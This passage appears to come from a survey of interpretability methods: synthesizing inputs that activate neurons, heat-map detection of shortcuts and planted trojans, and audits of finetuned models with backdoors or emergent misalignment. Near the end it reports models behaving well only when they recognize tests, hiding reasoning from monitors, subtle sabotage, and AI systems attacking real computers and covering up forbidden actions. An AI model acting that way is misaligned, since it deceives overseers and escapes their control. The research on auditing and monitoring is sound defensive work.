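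Fel and colleagues attribute the poor results in human studies to unrealistic images and to using those images in isolation. Their experiment supports the first explanation. The evidence for the second is weaker, because in Zimmermann and colleagues' 2021 occlusion test, a mixture of synthesized images and photographs helped no more than photographs alone. But participants in that test could only look at the images, while a researcher can also edit a picture, measure the activation again and ablate the neuron.

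Making the images more realistic also reduces the original advantage, because images closer to natural photographs reproduce more of the coincidences in them and add less to a search through a dataset. Fel and colleagues concede that an informative image may sometimes have to look unnatural, for instance when a network relies on a pattern it should ignore. Participants in the human experiments answered questions only about photographs, so the experiments didn't test the technique on inputs that no one has collected, such as a hidden trigger that someone has planted in a network, where a dataset is least useful.

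## Synthesizing text that makes a neuron respond

Image synthesis follows the gradient in small steps, and each step produces another image. This fails for text because there is nothing halfway between two words. A language model receives each token as a vector, called its embedding. Suppose "car" has the embedding (0, 1), "apple" has (1, 2), and the gradient of a neuron's activation with respect to the embedding is (2, −1). With a step size of 0.1, one step along the gradient turns "car" into (0.2, 0.9), which isn't the embedding of "apple" or any other word.

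Taking more steps doesn't help. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, ran this search for 924 units in BERT. The synthesized inputs had an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the best real word. But their cosine similarity to the nearest word averaged only 0.124, less than the 0.15 between "sofa" and "unit". Replacing each input with its nearest word doesn't solve the problem either, because for 99.7 percent of the units, another word activated the unit more.

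Baeumel and colleagues go too far in concluding that words use only about 3 percent of a unit's potential and that explaining a unit in words is therefore doubtful. In ordinary use, BERT receives only the embeddings of real tokens, so its response to other inputs does not affect its behavior. Baeumel and colleagues also tried only single words, and a longer text might have activated the units more strongly. The units they studied, like those Bolukbasi and colleagues studied in BERT, were not hidden units of an MLP layer.

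### Mixtures of words

One solution is to let each position in the text hold a mixture of words during the search, then gradually narrow the mixture to a single word. In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) give every word in the vocabulary a probability at each position. The model receives the average of the word embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. For example, an equal mixture of "car" and "apple" is the midpoint of their embeddings. Because the probabilities can change smoothly, the search can follow the gradient.

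The best mixture may still be a blend that no real text could produce. To prevent this, they used a technique called Gumbel-softmax:

weights = softmax((log p + g) / τ)

Here g is random noise, drawn separately for each word, and τ is a temperature that falls during the search. Without the noise, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 stay the same at τ = 1 but become 0.98 and 0.02 at τ = 0.1. The noise follows a distribution that gives the less likely word the larger value 40 percent of the time, which keeps the search from settling on the more likely word too early.

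Poerner and colleagues synthesized text for neurons in a small recurrent network trained on photo captions. One half of the network predicts the next word of a caption and the other half predicts visual features of the scene. Gumbel-softmax produced five-word texts with higher activations than those found by searching existing captions, while simpler versions of the method did worse than the search. For one neuron in the visual half, the best caption excerpt was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", with an activation of 48.44. The synthetic text "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas" reached 64.46.

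The synthetic texts make little sense, but they corrected two impressions from the captions. All captions contain words like "a" and "and", but the synthetic texts for the visual half rarely did, which suggests that this half does not respond to them. For the neuron that predicts "race", the best caption excerpt mentioned only a horse, while the synthetic text combined horses with motorcycles.

The technique did not carry over to larger models. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) tried to adapt feature visualization to BERT in *What does BERT dream of?*, but *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) describes the attempt as unsuccessful.

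### Swapping one token at a time

Most later methods keep real tokens throughout and use the gradient only to suggest replacements. The predicted effect of a swap is the dot product of the gradient and the change in the embedding. Replacing "car" with "apple" changes the embedding by (1, 1), so with the gradient of (2, −1) the predicted change in activation is 2 − 1 = 1. A single backward pass can predict the effect of swapping any token in the vocabulary into any position.

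These predictions are unreliable because a swap is a large jump and the gradient describes only small steps. The program therefore runs the model on a sample of the most promising candidates and keeps the best one. Here is one such step for an imaginary neuron that responds to fruit, with invented numbers:

| Text | Predicted change | Actual activation |
|---|---|---|
| the red car (start) | – | 1 |
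| the red apple | +1 | 4 |
| fruit red car | +2 | 5 |
| the banana car | +3 | 0.5 |

The swap predicted to raise the activation most actually lowers it. The program keeps "fruit red car" and starts the next round from there. This method is called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG).

Left to itself, GCG usually ends in gibberish that mixes languages, punctuation and pieces of words. Thompson and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for unlikely text:

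score = activation − λ · cross-entropy

The cross-entropy of a text is the average, over all its tokens, of −log(probability), where a language model computes each token's probability from the text before it. Suppose "the red apple" has an activation of 4 and a cross-entropy of 4, while "fruit red car" has an activation of 5 and a cross-entropy of 8. Each text's score is its activation minus λ times its cross-entropy. With λ = 0, "fruit red car" scores higher, 5 to 4. With λ = 0.5, "the red apple" scores 4 − 2 = 2 and "fruit red car" scores 5 − 4 = 1.

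No single λ suits every neuron, so evolutionary prompt optimization (EPO) improves eight texts at once, each with a different λ. In every round, it creates 32 variants of each text and keeps the best variant for each λ. This produces texts ranging from fluent ones with moderate activations to strange ones with very high activations. Someone studying the neuron can then choose how much fluency to give up for a higher activation.

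### The "example" neuron

Thompson and colleagues applied EPO to Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters. Neuron 5 in layer 10 responded to "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple". Combinations such as "ie for example" also activated it strongly. This suggests that the neuron adds up evidence from several phrases, which would be hard for researchers to discover from ordinary text because people rarely write those phrases together.

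They compared the synthetic texts with the 64 strongest examples from 500 million tokens of text. At a cross-entropy of 4, close to the average of 3.7 for real passages of the same length, the synthetic texts produced activations 1 to 1.5 units higher. But when they searched for texts with a cross-entropy below 6 that aligned the residual stream with random directions, examples from a dataset did slightly better than synthetic ones.

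A text that strongly activates a neuron doesn't always reveal what the neuron does. For neuron 1000 in layer 3, EPO found texts with higher activations than the best dataset example. These texts contained words such as "modules" and "subsystem", numbered list items and the word "depending", but Thompson and colleagues could not work out what the neuron does. To see which parts of a text mattered, they replaced each token with 32 alternatives and measured the change in activation. For this neuron, only the last few tokens of each synthetic text mattered.

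Even the "example" neuron responded to many unrelated texts, with activations up to 5. Above 5, nearly all the texts that activated it had to do with examples. A search for the maximum activation therefore misses the unrelated texts.

### Fluent text for a chosen feature

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on 205 sparse-autoencoder features from two language models. The features varied in how often they activate, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or whole passages. Only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 counted, because lower values often mean repetition and higher ones gibberish.

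Two extensions of EPO can change several tokens at once. This matters when a word consists of two tokens, since replacing only one of them may make the text worse even if replacing both would improve it. In EPO-Assist, GPT-4o writes new variations of the current texts every 50 rounds. EPO-Inpainting pauses every 15 rounds, keeps the quarter of the tokens that contribute most to the activation along with some random ones, and has another language model fill in the rest.

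| Method | Features on which it beat the best dataset examples |
|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 96.9% |
| EPO | 95.1% |
| EPO-Assist | 94.9% |
| GCG | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o alone | 17.3% |

Used alone, GPT-4o had the feature's published description and top-activating examples, but no access to the model's internals. On the 102 features from the smaller model, GPT-4o's texts reached on average 0.45 times the highest activation in the dataset, while EPO-Inpainting's reached 3.79 times.

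The cross-entropy limit of 9 makes these results look better than they are. Thompson and colleagues considered 12-token texts ordinary only up to a cross-entropy of about 6. The two limits come from different models and text lengths, but the gap is large, since each additional unit makes the average token almost three times less likely. Graham and colleagues found that human ratings of fluency closely followed cross-entropy on a subset of examples, but they also concede that cross-entropy favors generic and repetitive sentences and depends on which model computes it.

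Synthetic texts sometimes showed that a feature's description was wrong. One feature responded mostly to the number "1", but its published description was misleading and GPT-4o wrote the wrong kind of text. For another feature, the dataset examples suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but EPO got higher activations with famous people from the past.

A search can also meet its target in an unhelpful way. In a separate task, the methods rewrote one sentence of a story to make the model predict a particular next word. In a story about a healthcare plan, the word was "rash", meaning hasty, but EPO produced a garbled sentence about shingles and fever, which made the model predict the skin condition. In 8 of 20 stories that Graham and colleagues inspected, EPO had inserted the target word itself. Text may likewise activate a neuron through a coincidence of spelling or meaning, though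 this can be informative if the neuron does respond to the spelling.

### Luck and the starting text

In 60 runs on the "example" neuron from different random starting texts, the highest activation EPO reached ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. A single run might have missed the texts that made the neuron understandable.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, investigated why it is hard to synthesize text that activates features of Gemma 2 2B. One reason is that the gradient is a poor guide to which token swaps will help. Among the 1,024 swaps it ranked highest at a position, those near the bottom improved the text almost as often as those near the top, although the largest gains tended to come from the top. Starting from text written by a language model led to higher activations than starting from random tokens in 62 percent of comparisons. Even with identical starting texts, the final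 activations varied by chance, typically spanning a range equal to a fifth of the highest activation in the dataset.

Cardoso and colleagues' method, ADAPT, first builds promising texts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability. It then alternates between token swaps based on the gradient and swaps based on the model's predictions, and keeps separate groups of texts so that one early success doesn't displace the others. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4 percent of 486 features. In the same comparison, GCG beat EPO on most features, the reverse of the ContextBench result, because Cardoso and colleagues compared activations without regard to fluency.

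They also questioned whether fluency helps people understand a feature. Adding a penalty for non-fluent text to GCG lowered the activations, and three raters, one of them an author, found the resulting texts no easier to interpret. Without the penalty, texts with higher activations were generally easier to interpret (correlation 0.645). But the raters had already seen an explanation of each feature and its top-activating examples, and they gave the highest mark to texts that matched these examples. The experiment therefore shows that people can recognize a known pattern in strange text, but not that they could discover an unknown one.

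Computing time also limits these methods. One EPO run took about 200 seconds on a single graphics processor, and every neuron needs its own runs. Searching a dataset also takes a lot of computation, but it can record thousands of neurons at once. Synthesis is therefore better suited to a few neurons of special interest, or to combinations that a dataset is unlikely to contain. For example, ADAPT found a text with the words "Stark magnet" that activated both a feature for Marvel films and one for magnets.

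### Language models that write the tests

A language model can also write ordinary test sentences and revise its guess about what the neuron responds to after each result, as MAIA does with pictures. GPT-4o's poor result in ContextBench doesn't rule this out, because the model had to rely on existing descriptions. The text-writing test by Tigges and colleagues succeeded with descriptions based on experiments.

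In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to propose several explanations of a feature and write a test sentence for each. After each measurement of the feature's activation, GPT-5 accepted, rejected or refined the explanation. One feature's published description was "English negative contractions", but sentences with "won't" and "don't" did not activate it, so the system narrowed the description to "can't". Another feature responded to locks in program code, which prevent two processes from changing the same data, but not to door locks.

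Han and colleagues then had a model write new sentences from each description alone, and counted how many reached half the feature's highest known activation. In the deepest layer tested of one model, the share rose from 12 percent with the published descriptions to 67 percent with the new ones. In the same layer of another model, it rose only from 9 to 28 percent. Each figure covers ten features. The measure also favors narrow descriptions, because a description like "can't" would score well even if the feature also responded to many other things.

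Such tests are stricter when they include texts that resemble the explanation but should not activate the feature. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not for each explanation. In one case, the system replaced a description about technology and troubleshooting with one about informal French. After up to four revisions, a revised explanation ranked first for 64 to 83 percent of features, depending on the language model. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because a random ranking of four revisions and one original would put a revision first 80 percent of the time.

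In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten AI agents the opposite task. Given a concept, such as Portuguese text, the agents had to find the best matching feature among 131,072 by writing texts and measuring activations. The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 on how well the feature separated texts about the concept from others, close to the 98.9 for features that experts had chosen. The researchers then strengthened each feature to see whether the model would write about the concept. On this test, the best agent scored 31.5 and the experts' features 57.8. The agents often designed sensible comparisons but misread the measurements.

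## Using the techniques to find faults in models

In the best-known fault revealed by heat maps, a classifier recognized horses by a line of text. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. One was a deep network. The other used Fisher vectors, an older design that summarizes small patches of a picture and isn't a neural network. Both were highly accurate, but for some horse pictures the network's heat map highlighted the horse and rider, while the other classifier's map highlighted a tag in the lower left corner that named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

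The researchers then edited the pictures to check the maps. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" but barely changed the network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". The usual accuracy test could not have exposed this shortcut, because the test photographs came from the same collection and had the same tags.

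Relevance maps also revealed an odd strategy in a network that played video pinball better than people do. After the network had trained for a long time, the maps didn't highlight the flippers. The network had learned to nudge the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a high-scoring switch without setting off the game's tilt penalty, though a real pinball machine would probably have ended the game.

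### Sorting many heat maps at once

Someone had to look at the right heat map to notice the tag, and nobody can look through thousands of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which computes relevance maps for many pictures of one category and sorts them into groups. A person then looks at a few examples from each group.

SpRAy sorts the maps with spectral clustering. This method links similar maps and records the strength of every link in a table A. It then computes

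L = D − A

where D contains each map's total link strength on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The eigenvalues of L are the numbers λ for which some nonzero list v satisfies L·v = λ·v. If the maps form completely separate groups, the number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of groups.

Suppose three maps highlight a horse and three highlight a corner. All links within each group have strength 1, and a single link of strength 0.1 connects the groups. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.06, 3, 3, 3 and 3.14. The jump after the second eigenvalue, called an eigengap, indicates two groups.

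SpRAy found four groups of maps for the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures. Maps in one group highlighted a horse and rider, and maps in another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. Maps in the other two highlighted the tag. One of these groups was for upright photographs and the other for wide ones, probably because the tag's position differs between them.

SpRAy also found a fault in the deep network that people had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 categories. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the edges of non-square ones. Airplane photographs mostly have plain blue sky at their borders, which gave the padding a recognizable look, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an airplane. An experiment confirmed the fault: changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. Since nobody had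 planted the fault, this is good evidence that the techniques can find unsuspected ones.

Clustering works here because many of the available pictures contain the shortcut. A shortcut that appears in none of them would not form a group.

### Shortcuts planted on purpose

Success stories don't show how often the techniques miss a fault, because nobody knows how many faults there were to find. One solution is to plant a fault and see whether people can find it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this with classifiers of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022).

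The researchers added one of three signals to the training pictures of a single category: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children before puberty. To confirm that a network had learned to use the signal as a shortcut, they took signal-free pictures that the network had assigned to other categories, added the signal, and measured the share that it now assigned to the marked category. If 180 out of 200 answers change this way, the score is 0.9. They counted a network as flawed if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores were below 0.1 for all three signals and every category.

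The researchers then compared explanations in three ways:

| Question | Explanations compared | High similarity means |
|---|---|---|
| Does the method reveal a known shortcut? | Flawed network's map and an ideal map that marks only the signal, for pictures with the signal | The method works |
| Would ordinary pictures arouse suspicion? | Flawed and normal networks' maps, for pictures without the signal | The flaw stays hidden |
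| Does the method raise false alarms? | Flawed and normal networks' maps, for pictures with the signal | The normal network looks flawed |

The researchers measured the similarity of heat maps with a score that is near zero for unrelated pictures and above 0.75 for pictures that look very much alike. They made the heat maps with the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. These methods could reveal the tag and the stripes if the researchers knew what to look for, but they were less effective for the blur and tended to raise false alarms. Heat maps of pictures without the signal gave no conclusive sign of a flaw.

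An addition to the small network shows why a shortcut can stay hidden in ordinary pictures. Let t be the brightness of a third pixel, in the corner where a tag might appear:

y = 2·h1 − h2 + 10·max(0, t − 1)

If x1 = 3, x2 = 1 and t = 0, the added neuron is off and the output is still 2. The gradient for x1 and x2 is still (1, −3), and integrated gradients with a black baseline gives them the same scores as before. Both methods give t a score of zero. If the tag raises t to 3, the output rises to 22. A person who examines only untagged pictures sees the same explanations as for a sound network. These explanations are faithful, because the shortcut doesn't affect the outputs for those pictures.

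The researchers also tested whether people would notice the shortcuts. They recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Each rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, and gave a reason. Only one group, chosen at random, knew about possible shortcuts. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, and others saw only the classifier's predictions.

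The study tested two more kinds of explanation. Concept activation measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user supplies, such as stripes. Training-point ranking lists the training pictures that most influenced a prediction. When participants did not know about the possible shortcuts, none of the explanations helped them detect one. When they did know, only concept activation helped, and only for visible signals. Concept activation can't reveal an unsuspected shortcut, because the user has to name the concept first.

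*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It proposes a measure that works for every type of explanation and argues that some types may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. But even if a flawed model's explanations differ measurably from a sound model's, that is not enough in practice, because the person checking a model rarely has a sound copy to compare it with. Lapuschkin and colleagues had a second classifier, and the contrast between the two maps made the tag easier to notice.

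### Heat maps and radiologists

Shortcuts are a practical problem in medicine. Adebayo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a network trained to detect hip fractures relied on the type of scanner. A heat map might help a doctor notice such a shortcut, but doctors more often see these maps as a guide to where the disease is.

*Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared seven kinds of heat map with areas that radiologists had marked on chest X-rays, using the agreement between radiologists as the standard. Grad-CAM generally located disease better than the other methods, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for small areas and complicated shapes.

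Small areas are especially hard to match with a coarse map. Suppose a diseased area covers 10 by 10 pixels and the map correctly marks the one cell that contains it, but that cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. The overlap is 100 pixels and the two areas together cover 1,024, so the overlap score is only about 0.10.

Agreement with radiologists also doesn't measure how faithful a map is to the network. If a network relies on a hospital tag, a faithful map marks the tag and scores zero. The results are therefore a good reason not to use these maps to locate disease, but they don't show whether the maps or the networks were at fault.

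### Hidden triggers

A trojan, or backdoor, is a fault that someone plants in a network so that a particular trigger causes a particular wrong answer. The network behaves normally without the trigger, so testing it on ordinary images doesn't reveal the trojan. Synthesized images should be better for finding it, because they can be generated without a picture of the trigger.

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper et al., 2023) tested whether these techniques can find faults in a model. The researchers planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. Each was triggered by a small patch pasted onto a picture, a style applied to the whole picture, or an ordinary object such as a fork. The researchers then tested 16 attribution methods and 7 methods that synthesize images.

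The experiment gave the attribution methods pictures that already contained the trigger, which someone looking for an unknown trojan would not have, but they often failed to identify it. Style triggers are particularly hard to show on a heat map because they affect the whole picture, while a heat map only highlights locations. The synthesis methods had the more realistic task of revealing a trigger without such pictures. This makes the experiment a better test of discovery than asking people whether a synthesized image looks like its category.

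### Neurons as detectors of harmful text

Researchers can use a language model's internal units to detect harmful text. They usually train a classifier on labeled examples of either the text or the model's activations. In a second study from November 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested whether a model's neurons could detect it without labels or further training.

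Either an AI agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons for detecting harmful text, using the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions of them, and the words that the Jacobian lens associated with their output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than trained classifiers. Neurons are therefore most useful when nobody has collected examples of the problem yet. A developer with plenty of labeled examples would usually do better to train a classifier.

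In 2024 Anthropic's researchers reported in the Transformer Circuits series that classifiers built on sparse-autoencoder features had advantages in a few situations for detecting text about biological weapons, but that classifiers built on raw activations were a strong alternative and much simpler. *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026* (2026) describes later systems that combined probes with ordinary classifiers, which reduced both the error rate and the computation needed.

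Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to steer models, by adding a multiple of a neuron's output weights to the residual stream regardless of the neuron's activation. If the output weights are (1, −2) and the residual stream is (3, 1), adding twice the weights changes it to (5, −3). This method worked about as well as using directions that researchers had trained for steering.

### Looking for hidden behavior in finetuned models

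Finetuning is further training that adapts a trained model to a new purpose. It can also give the model a behavior its users don't expect. An auditor who has both the original and finetuned models can compare them, which is much easier than searching the finetuned model alone.

Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. They used models that researchers had trained to have a fault. Some had backdoors. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly much more widely. A third kind had acquired a trait through subliminal learning, from another model's outputs that seemed unrelated to the trait.

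The comparison helped auditors find the hidden behaviors from the weights. Finetuning had mostly reused existing neurons in the roles they had acquired during the original training. This makes an audit easier because descriptions of the original neurons can still help to interpret the finetuned model. However, a planted behavior may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, since researchers usually train it into a model with many consistent examples.

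In the same study, Shone and Dunlap tested public models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, a process called unlearning. Most of the unlearning methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, through mechanisms that resembled backdoors. A low score on a test of this knowledge would therefore be falsely reassuring. Inspecting neurons helped to explain this fault, which the models' answers alone would not have revealed.

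Auditors can also compare models through a lens. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* recounts how earlier researchers used the Jacobian lens on two models with planted faults. The lens showed the words "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, and "secretly" and "trick" in one inclined to write malicious code. Such words are useful clues, but an auditor who already knows the fault will recognize them more easily.

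A unit can differ greatly between two models without causing the new behavior. To investigate emergent misalignment, OpenAI's researchers had used a two-step method that first selected the sparse-autoencoder features whose activations had changed most. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) instead uses attribution to find the features that contribute to misaligned answers. Suppose one feature's activation rises by 5 and adds 0.1 per unit of activation to the logit of a harmful word, while another's rises by 1 and adds 2 per unit. The first feature changed more, but it adds only 0.5 to the logit, compared with 2 for the second.

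### Comparing tools on the same audit

Researchers can compare tools directly by having auditors use them on a model whose fault is known to the researchers but not to the auditors. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of a method that describes a model's internal states in ordinary sentences.

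The method trains two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone:

activation a → description → reconstructed activation â

Training rewards the pair for making â close to a. Leaving out important information makes the reconstruction worse, so the descriptions tend to become more informative. But training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. The two copies could in principle use a misleading phrase as a code for some activation, as long as both used it the same way.

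In the benchmark, AI agents had to investigate an intentionally misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with access to the descriptions did better than agents with the comparison tools, and could succeed even without the model's training data, which an outside auditor may not have. The method's inventors ran this test themselves, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers also used the descriptions to find cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so. Since a fluent description can still be wrong, they checked these findings with other methods, such as changing the prompt.

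Automated audits still have limits. According to *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026*, audits before release caught models that openly sabotaged their work, but people had to read the transcripts. Automated agents working alone missed subtle sabotage. The faults in these models were also planted, so successes can be counted, but the results give little indication of how many accidental faults an audit would find.

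### How laboratories choose what to work on

In late 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind concluded in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the field should judge its methods by tasks like these. Their team had moved away from trying to reverse engineer whole networks. It would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on tasks with a clear outcome, such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model.

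The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. It had spent much of 2024 on them, mostly measuring how accurately and sparsely they rebuilt a model's activations, but better scores did not show whether the features were useful. The team then tried practical tasks. It had predicted that classifiers built on the features would generalize better to unfamiliar inputs, but they mostly did not. Sparse autoencoders were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, including a hidden goal. For a known question, the team recommends collecting suitable examples and trying the simplest methods first.

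In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly dropped to zero, because the model often recognized the tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers computed a direction for this recognition from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's internal states. If the states for the two prompts were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction would be (2, 0), and subtracting it from a state of (4, 2) would leave (2, 2). Subtracting the real direction raised the rate of misaligned behavior to about 8 percent.

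The intervention exposed a problem that the ordinary tests had missed, even though no one understood most of the network. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the single pair of prompts. But Nanda and colleagues caution that it is hard to tell whether such a change in behavior comes from stopping the model from recognizing the test or from a side effect of the intervention.

They regard full reverse engineering as one bet among several and think it still looks far out of reach. Sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of disappearing. Models can also compensate when researchers remove a part, which makes ablations harder to interpret. They think researchers should show that even ambitious work helps with practical tasks.

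A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking the networks into interpretable parts and describing how these work together. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities include detecting misaligned intentions that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behavior. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalize.

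Developers can learn less from a model's written reasoning than they used to. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of a model's computation doesn't appear in the text, people looking for faults have to examine its activations.

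Another reason is that the faults are no longer all planted. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and Anthropic's team has investigated several such incidents. These investigations, like the work by Tan and colleagues on benchmark mistakes, begin with a known failure, so the researchers know which output to trace. A monitor has to find the failure first, often among a very large number of harmless outputs. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, it will produce 1,000 false alarms for every million harmless answers.
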